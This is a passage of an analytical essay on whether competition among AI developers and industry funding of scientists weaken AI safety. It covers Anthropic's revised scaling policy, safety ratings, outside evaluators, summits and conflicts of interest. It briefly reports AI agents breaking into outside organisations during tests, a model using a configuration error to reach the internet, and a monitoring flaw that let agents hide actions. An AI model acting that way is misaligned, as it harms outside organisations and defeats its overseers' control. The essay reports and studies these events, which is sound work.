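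Developers usually publish a system card, which explains how they tested a new model and what could go wrong. Tom's Guide describes reports that came months after a launch or never came, and accusations that OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't take safety seriously. xAI missed its own deadline for a promised safety report. OpenAI responded to the criticism by creating a web page with regularly updated test results.

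When a developer publishes a model's test results late, outsiders have a harder time checking the model, but the developer may still have done the tests on time. It is also hard to say how much competition contributed to the delays, because teams miss deadlines in industries with little competition too. The best evidence would be a comparison of launches rushed to beat a rival with launches where no rival was close, but nobody seems to have made one.

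### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has been much more explicit about its reasons. In September 2023, it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model crossed a certain capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If those safeguards weren't ready, it would stop training or releasing the model.

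Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains the change as a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the leader's reasoning in the race model.

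The new policy still has some promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that theirs are safe | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
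| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic is free to pause in that situation, and it added a sentence in April 2026 to make this clearer, but it has not promised to do so.

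Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for. So if competition lowered Anthropic's standards, it did so through the company's expectations of its rivals, and those expectations could be wrong. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's warning about self-fulfilling assumptions applies here, because other developers may read the new policy and conclude that they can't rely on Anthropic to stop either.

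Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies have also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

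A company with no competitors would face the same unclear tests and the same impossible security standard, but it could wait until the science improved. Waiting is harder when rivals may pull ahead, which probably explains why Anthropic treated these problems as reasons to change the promise and not to slow down. One executive gave roughly this explanation to TIME, as quoted by Semafor, saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

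It is less clear how much the change matters. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It weakened promises about future models, such as security against theft by states, which is now only a recommendation for the industry. Earlier versions of the policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, in an "extreme emergency" under the 2023 version and, under the October 2024 version, whenever another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

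The timing is more troubling than Anthropic's explanation suggests. Under the old policy, a model would cross one threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in its new policy and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could double the speed of AI progress.

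In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025, the company released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Eight days before Obsolete's report, Anthropic also narrowed the third level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company said that so few employees could steal one that the change hardly affected the risk.

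Each of these changes has a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic published them all. In February 2026 it also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, even though it had concluded that the old threshold did not require one. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company revises it just before it would become hard to keep. This pattern fits the race model, though it would look much the same if Anthropic had no close rivals and simply wanted to avoid the burden.

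### How outsiders rate the developers

If competition were making the AI industry less careful, the effect should appear in more than one company's policies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang and co-authors, examined eight promises that leading AI companies made to the US government in 2023 on testing before release, security and earning public trust. It scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17 per cent.

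These scores reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did, and there are good reasons to keep security details private. The version of the promises that the first seven companies signed in July 2023 also applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether companies became less careful as competition grew.

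The Future of Life Institute publishes its ratings repeatedly, so they give slightly more evidence of change. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, its staff collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. They sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, choosing for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

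No company got better than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall scores, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and an A is worth 4. These are the results for the top three:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
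| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all received an F. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or abandoned a pledge to pause if their models approached a dangerous threshold, and that some of them now made it depend on competitors. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the worry is that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

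The grades fit one prediction of the race model, that the team that is behind takes fewer precautions than the leader. But other explanations fit at least as well. A large company can afford a bigger safety team and more people to document its work. The index attributes part of the Chinese companies' ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to their own efforts. It also describes Mistral's leaders as playing down or even dismissing the gravest risks, so they may not believe in the danger.

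The grades also do not show a general collapse. Anthropic had a C+ and OpenAI a C in the July 2025 edition too. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute campaigns on AI risks, and several reviewers are well known for their concern about them, so a panel more sceptical of those risks might have graded the companies less harshly, especially on existential safety. It would still have found the same four changes to pledges, because they are in the companies' own documents.

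### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against the race prediction comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training too.

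In September, OpenAI stopped work again, this time on training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. According to press reports in September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October.

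These cases show that developers can pause even with rivals close behind, but both pauses were short. A company that is three months ahead can stop for two weeks and keep most of its lead. The two companies also had similar accidents in the same summer, so neither had to pause while the other continued. Neither case shows what a developer would do if it alone discovered a danger and expected to need six months to fix it.

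The pauses also followed incidents that the public knew about or soon would, after which carelessness becomes expensive for the developer itself. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth before safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but a company that cared only about profit could have paused to avoid such lawsuits. Shelving a model may also be good business if customers can't trust it to follow instructions.

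Some developers took precautions without a public accident to prompt them, though these measures were less burdensome. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, when it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold that required them. It later wrote that these safeguards came at a reasonable cost. In February and March 2026, before the July attack, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The developers decided which private information METR could publish.

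The events of 2026 fit a weaker version of the race prediction, in which developers willingly make small sacrifices for safety and larger ones after a scare. A long pause by one leading developer, without an accident and while its rivals kept going, would be much better evidence that firms can resist competition, but nothing close to that happened.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

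According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development. But Amodei also described the proposal for such evaluators as the key step for checking any later promise to slow down. Rivals would need these checks because each could gain by cheating on an agreement.

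By November, the two companies had given outsiders quite different terms:

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff work with company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
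| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which employees they may speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
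| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models during training to find unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

The terms of OpenAI's safety programme fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the access he had offered. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent review would not let OpenAI set so many of the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pledge remains unmet but credits the company with voluntarily bringing in credible evaluators. He hopes the programme will lead to something stronger, and OpenAI presents it as a first phase.

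OpenAI announced the programme after the Hugging Face attack and in the same week as California's lawsuit, and it cited its commitments under September's White House accord, so the claim that "nobody was forcing it" may be too generous.

Still, OpenAI's evaluators have gained some freedom to discuss their work. When METR (2026) published an evaluation of an OpenAI model in June 2026, it noted that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the text. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses that under the new arrangement Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what Apollo could not see.

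Anthropic's terms are better, but it did not offer all of them freely. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, and Anthropic became more open during the talks. Anthropic now has no veto over METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

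Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks even this oversight by METR is far too little. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Six people at a large company will certainly miss things. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people.

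Outsiders can still find real problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The real test of the arrangement will come when an evaluator finds a problem that would be expensive to fix and the company has to decide whether to delay a model because of it.

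### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also moved away from caution, at least in what they say. In November 2023, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, the European Union and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set. The pledges that Anthropic and others had weakened by 2026 were versions of this promise.

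The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Its main statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the French government used the event to announce large private investments. US Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said, among other objections, that the text did too little on national security. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit, and its themes were people, planet and progress.

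The summits' titles alone show the change of emphasis, but that change is a less reliable guide to what governments do. The organisers of the Bletchley summit commissioned the international scientific report on AI safety, and new editions came out before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that government-backed AI safety or security institutes have spread to more countries, although in its assessment work on responsible AI is not keeping up with the speed of deployment.

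Hosts also choose the subject of a summit. France had an AI industry to promote, and India had good reason to care more about whether poorer countries would benefit from AI than about an AI catastrophe, a risk few of its voters had heard of. The summits could therefore focus less on AI risks even if neither government had become less worried about them.

### Rivalry with China

American officials have often given competition with China as a reason to avoid strict AI rules. The White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, described the United States as being in a race for global dominance. A government that believes the winner will gain lasting military power could sincerely fear that strict rules at home would give that power to a rival.

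But American policy changed more suddenly than the rivalry did. President Biden's administration was also determined to stay ahead of China, and restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 for that reason, yet it ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump cancelled that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican Party had promised in its platform the previous July. The DeepSeek model that convinced many Americans that China was catching up came out that same day, too late to have influenced him. The change of president therefore explains the cancellation better than any change in the race does.

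Lobbying and changed beliefs are harder to rule out. Some of Trump's supporters in the technology industry had opposed Biden's order, and they may have influenced the platform. Many Republicans also thought the danger was exaggerated and that the order gave officials too much power over private companies. They could have thought so without competition from China, although that competition made their argument more persuasive.

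The chip licences are another reason to doubt that fear of China drives everything. A government that put the race first would probably have been more cautious about selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers. American officials seem to give the rivalry more weight when deciding whether to regulate American developers than when deciding whether to sell chips to Chinese ones.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivals can evidently cooperate when an accident would harm both and neither would fall behind by taking part.

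Neither country has to train fewer models or let anyone inspect its data centres to hold a dialogue, though. If the two governments accepted a limit that slowed them both, and had some way to check each other's compliance, that would be stronger evidence against the race prediction. The companies' experience with evaluators suggests that checking compliance will be difficult, because even Anthropic and METR, which both wanted an agreement, had trouble settling what an outsider could see and publish.

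## Whether scientists' interests shape their judgement of risk

Companies, governments and voters depend on scientists to tell them how dangerous AI is. But scientists have salaries, grants and reputations at stake, and people on both sides of the debate suspect their opponents of being swayed by these interests. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought it was a problem that people trust AI companies' research because the companies have the best scientists, even though the companies have business reasons to make their models look robust. Another said the AI safety community was probably prejudiced against research from traditional universities.

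### What scientists stand to gain

A scientist at a frontier developer usually earns a high salary and owns part of the company, so she could lose a lot of money if a safety scare hurt the company. She also gets computing power and data that few universities can match. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Companies produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. Neil Thompson, who wrote *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, told MIT Sloan that the cost of this research was pricing academics out.

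According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), 70 per cent of new doctoral graduates now go straight into industry. Even a professor who takes no company money may therefore want to stay on good terms with the companies that will hire her students.

Other interests push scientists towards alarm. Foundations and wealthy donors pay for research on catastrophic risks, journalists quote people with frightening forecasts, and governments want advice about dangers they take seriously. A researcher who receives a grant to study a danger and concludes that it is small may struggle to renew the grant. Funders concerned about AI risk supported both the race experiment and the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts. Yet the debate barely changed the sceptics' views, so such funding doesn't always determine the results.

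One person can also have interests on both sides. A safety researcher at Anthropic may own shares that could lose value if the public panics, but her career matters more if AI is dangerous. Knowing who employs her isn't enough to predict which way she would be biased.

### Why a link between pay and opinion proves little

People tend to choose employers who share their views, and employers tend to choose people who fit in. Suppose 200 new AI scientists are evenly split between those who worry about a catastrophe and those who don't. A company hires 60 of the unworried and 20 of the worried, perhaps because few worried scientists apply. Nobody changes their mind. In a survey, 75 per cent of the company's scientists would be unworried, compared with 33 per cent of the others. It would look as if the company's money had made its scientists complacent.

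A company can also influence its scientists without making their views differ from those of other experts. A developer known for taking safety seriously might hire unusually worried people and gradually reassure them until they were about as worried as everyone else. Surveys that sort experts by profession, such as the one of 111 people in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), can't rule out either effect if they ask people only once.

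Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate selection from influence. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) followed 11,535 professors who changed universities, comparing each professor's work in the five years before and after the move with the year just before it. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between them, and the study also adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given year. It measured things like publications and citations, but researchers could apply the same method to the opinions of scientists who leave universities for AI companies.

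Suppose scientists who moved from universities to AI companies put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent beforehand and 6 per cent two years later. If similar scientists who stayed in universities went from 10 to 8 per cent over the same period, the move might explain 2 points of the fall. But it might explain none of the fall, because some people are already becoming less worried when they take a job at an AI company. Comparing those who moved with people who narrowly missed getting such a job would help. For grants, the best design would be a lottery among qualified applicants, since only luck would separate recipients from the rest. The researchers would also need to ask for opinions in confidence, because a new employee may keep her old view but stop expressing it.

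A company can distort a whole field by choosing which scientists to fund, even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose five scientists study how users misuse AI and another five study flaws in the AI systems themselves, and all publish at the same rate. If a company funds only the first five and they double their output, two thirds of the papers will be about users. Every paper may be honest and correct, but a politician who reads them could easily conclude that users are the main problem. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how the tobacco industry promoted research into the link between asbestos and lung cancer. The link is real, but the research drew attention away from cigarettes.

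### How far industry money reaches

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked for financial ties between technology companies and computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors for awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to include scholarships and past jobs, even internships.

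| Professors | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All those whose funding is known | 52% | 84% |
| All 267, if the unknown cases have no ties | 29% | 47% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics whose funding is known | 58% | 97% |
| All 49 with a paper on AI ethics, if the unknown cases have no ties | 39% | 65% |

In Abdalla and Abdalla's study of four elite universities, 118 professors gave too little information to classify their direct funding. The share of professors with such funding was 29 per cent if none of the 118 had any, and 73 per cent if all of them did. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) states that a large majority of academic computer scientists have had funding from big technology companies or worked for them. The study supports this only for professors at those four universities whose finances are known. Abdalla and Abdalla also count an internship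 from 15 years ago the same as a large current grant.

Abdalla and Abdalla did not check whether professors with ties to technology companies reached different conclusions, and they say they can't prove that these companies meant to influence anyone. They compare technology companies with the tobacco industry partly because courts forced tobacco companies to release the documents that revealed their motives. They also point out that Google has itself dismissed critical research because a rival, Oracle, funded the group behind it.

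Industry's share looks much smaller if one counts papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year covered. These are minimum figures, because they leave out papers whose authors worked for a company or had its money but didn't mention a grant. They also exclude NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, which was missing from the database. The two studies can both be right, because a professor may get one grant from Google and write dozens of papers without it.

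### Which risks scientists study

The best evidence that commercial interests matter concerns the choice of subject. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Their counts give these rates:

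| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False or inaccurate output, including coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about inaccurate output twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. This fits the theory of externalities, because paying customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up, while misinformation and phishing mostly hurt other people.

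The overall difference is much smaller than these two subjects suggest. Papers on any of the risky uses and behaviours that Strauss and colleagues searched for made up only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. If universities neglect these subjects almost as much, company profits can't be the main reason for the neglect. Academics have less access to data about how people use AI products, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep private. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, and companies may study some of these problems without publishing the results.

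Industry money does not appear to lead scientists away from AI risk in general. Strauss and colleagues found that 16 per cent of company papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of university papers. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and largely left bias to academics. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to both commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely but catastrophic dangers. Some company scientists therefore give more attention to the gravest risks than academics do. Alignment also makes products more useful, so a company may have a commercial reason to fund it as well as a safety one.

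Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers more data, which would benefit researchers like themselves. This is no reason to doubt their counts, but it shows that most people in this debate have something to gain.

The most thorough recent study of industry ties, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), is about social media. It checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or written papers with their employees during the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules, which ranged from three to five years.

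They found such ties in 49 per cent of the articles, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20 per cent. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties. Most individual authors had none, but a small group had long relationships with the companies, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of funding and collaboration. Many of the ties were weak, since the most common kind was co-writing a paper with a company employee. But the search missed much of the funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors, they found that only 14 per cent of the years in which companies funded the editors had appeared in public records.

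Authors with industry ties were more common in research on why people share false stories and less common in research on how the platforms work. Meta would presumably prefer findings that blame careless users over findings that blame the design of its product. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that they can't tell whether the ties changed what scientists studied or the companies picked scientists who already had suitable interests. They also disclose ties of their own. Meta once gave a grant to a project that listed one of them as senior personnel, and Microsoft has funded a research centre to which two of them belong. Their article isn't friendly to either company, so a tie doesn't determine what someone concludes.

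### What scientists conclude

It is harder to show that money changes what scientists believe about a risk. The classic evidence comes from research on passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. The reviewers were judging much the same evidence, so differences in the evidence can't easily explain why they disagreed.

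| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero took account of each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and found that only the authors' industry ties predicted its conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* wrongly reported that authors with ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds were about 88 times as high, while the likelihood was about seven times as high (94 per cent against 13 per cent), which is still an enormous difference.

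Even this result can't show whether tobacco companies influenced scientists' judgement or hired people who already doubted the harm. Internal documents later revealed at least one case of influence. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, Philip Morris commissioned a review article whose author first concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. Company executives persuaded him to write that the smoke's role was "less well established". He disclosed the company's funding but not how much the company had influenced the text. By 2004, other medical articles had cited the review at least 19 times.

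Scientists studying AI could in principle be as biased as those tobacco reviewers. But decades of health data could prove a reviewer of passive smoking wrong, and nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe. This makes bias harder to detect and may make it easier for people to believe what suits them. Tobacco companies also publicly denied a danger they privately acknowledged, whereas several AI companies warn of catastrophe in their own documents, so a scientist at Anthropic who called AI dangerous would be agreeing with her employer.

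An AI version of Barnes and Bero's study would collect reviews of one question, such as whether language models help amateurs make biological weapons, and compare the conclusions of authors with different funders. The recent studies of AI research count topics, citations and grants, so they can't be used to make this comparison.

The closest thing to a comparison of beliefs is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026), which used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. In a supplementary analysis, guests from industry were less pessimistic than academics. This is weak evidence that interests shape beliefs, since optimists may be more likely to join or found AI companies, and the podcast's host chose the guests. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel showed no such divide in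 its forecasts of AI's progress and effects.

When guests disagreed about existential risk, about two thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and only about a ninth concerned values. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about anyone's motives, and they analysed what guests said, which may not reflect why they believed it. Several worried guests, however, thought that researchers were in denial because the risks are unsettling, while another guest attributed fear of AI to prominent men's anxiety about no longer being the smartest people around. Neither explanation is evidence about the risk. Motivated belief could persist longest in forecasts, because it may take decades to find out who was right.

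The link between commercial interests and what scientists study is therefore better documented than the link between those interests and what scientists believe. What scientists study can still affect what they believe. If few scientists study how chatbots manipulate lonely people, few will find evidence of it, and an honest reviewer may conclude that the danger is unproven.

### What scientists are free to say

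A company can control what its scientists publish without changing what they believe. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing about certain subjects. In 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She soon left, and the two sides still dispute whether Google fired her or accepted her resignation.

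Companies also hold back research to protect their lead. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of published papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind was publishing less for competitive reasons, but note that it had taken on more product work, which leaves less time for papers. When a company doesn't publish a paper, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping a new training method secret or hiding a danger.

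Some companies have restricted what former employees can say. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. The threat could still have worked, because an employee with most of her savings in the company's shares had good reason to sign.

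Agreements that bar departing scientists from criticising a company can mislead the public even if every scientist who speaks is honest. Suppose ten scientists leave a company and four of them think it is reckless. If those four have signed such an agreement and keep quiet, a journalist who calls all ten will hear only from people who think the company is fine.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed a public letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar people from criticizing the companies over risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers they worried about weren't yet regulated.

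California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and it doesn't cover conversations with journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

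These laws are better suited to reporting facts than judgements. They are more useful to an engineer who knows that her company faked a safety test than to a scientist who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, because the scientist has nothing concrete to report. They therefore do little to protect the sort of opinion experts disagree about most.

### Speaking at a cost

People are more likely to be sincere about an opinion when they stand to lose by it than when they stand to gain. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy and he was able to keep the shares, but he didn't know this would happen when he refused, so it is hard to explain his choice by money.

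Other departures are harder to interpret. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that the company was putting products before safety. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, a competitor. He could have been entirely sincere, but he risked less by criticising OpenAI than someone with no other job to go to would have. Leaving can also bring attention, invitations to testify or a job at a safety organisation. An employee who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can more easily afford to give up the rest.

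Resignations are also a poor guide to what most scientists at a company think. Scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign over it, and newspapers don't report that they stayed. Many of those who stay may be just as worried as those who leave, but believe they can do more good inside the company.

People known for alarming forecasts can also speak against their interests. In 2025, for example, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts for AGI to later dates. Such changes deserve more weight than statements that please the speaker's employer or admirers, though people who sacrifice a great deal for a belief can still be wrong about it.

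## How to tell deliberate neglect from honest disagreement

Few people give up a fortune to show that they mean what they say, so outsiders usually have to infer motives from ordinary behaviour. But a company that sincerely doubts a danger can behave just like one that privately fears it.

When someone plays down a risk, it helps to ask whether she believes what she says and whether she would still believe it if her interests were different. In an honest disagreement, both answers are yes. Motivated belief lies between honest disagreement and deliberate neglect, because the person is sincere but would have reached a different view if it had suited her.

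People may not recognise that their beliefs are motivated. For example, a factory manager might receive two reports on a chemical his factory uses. He reads the one that finds it safe and puts the other aside for when he has more time, but never reads it. A year later, he can honestly say that the evidence he has read is reassuring. But he would have read the second report at once if a competitor had been using the chemical instead.

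### Choosing not to know

Economists have seen people avoid unwelcome information in the laboratory. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber asked participants to choose between option A, which paid the participant $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. When participants could see all the amounts, 74 per cent chose B.

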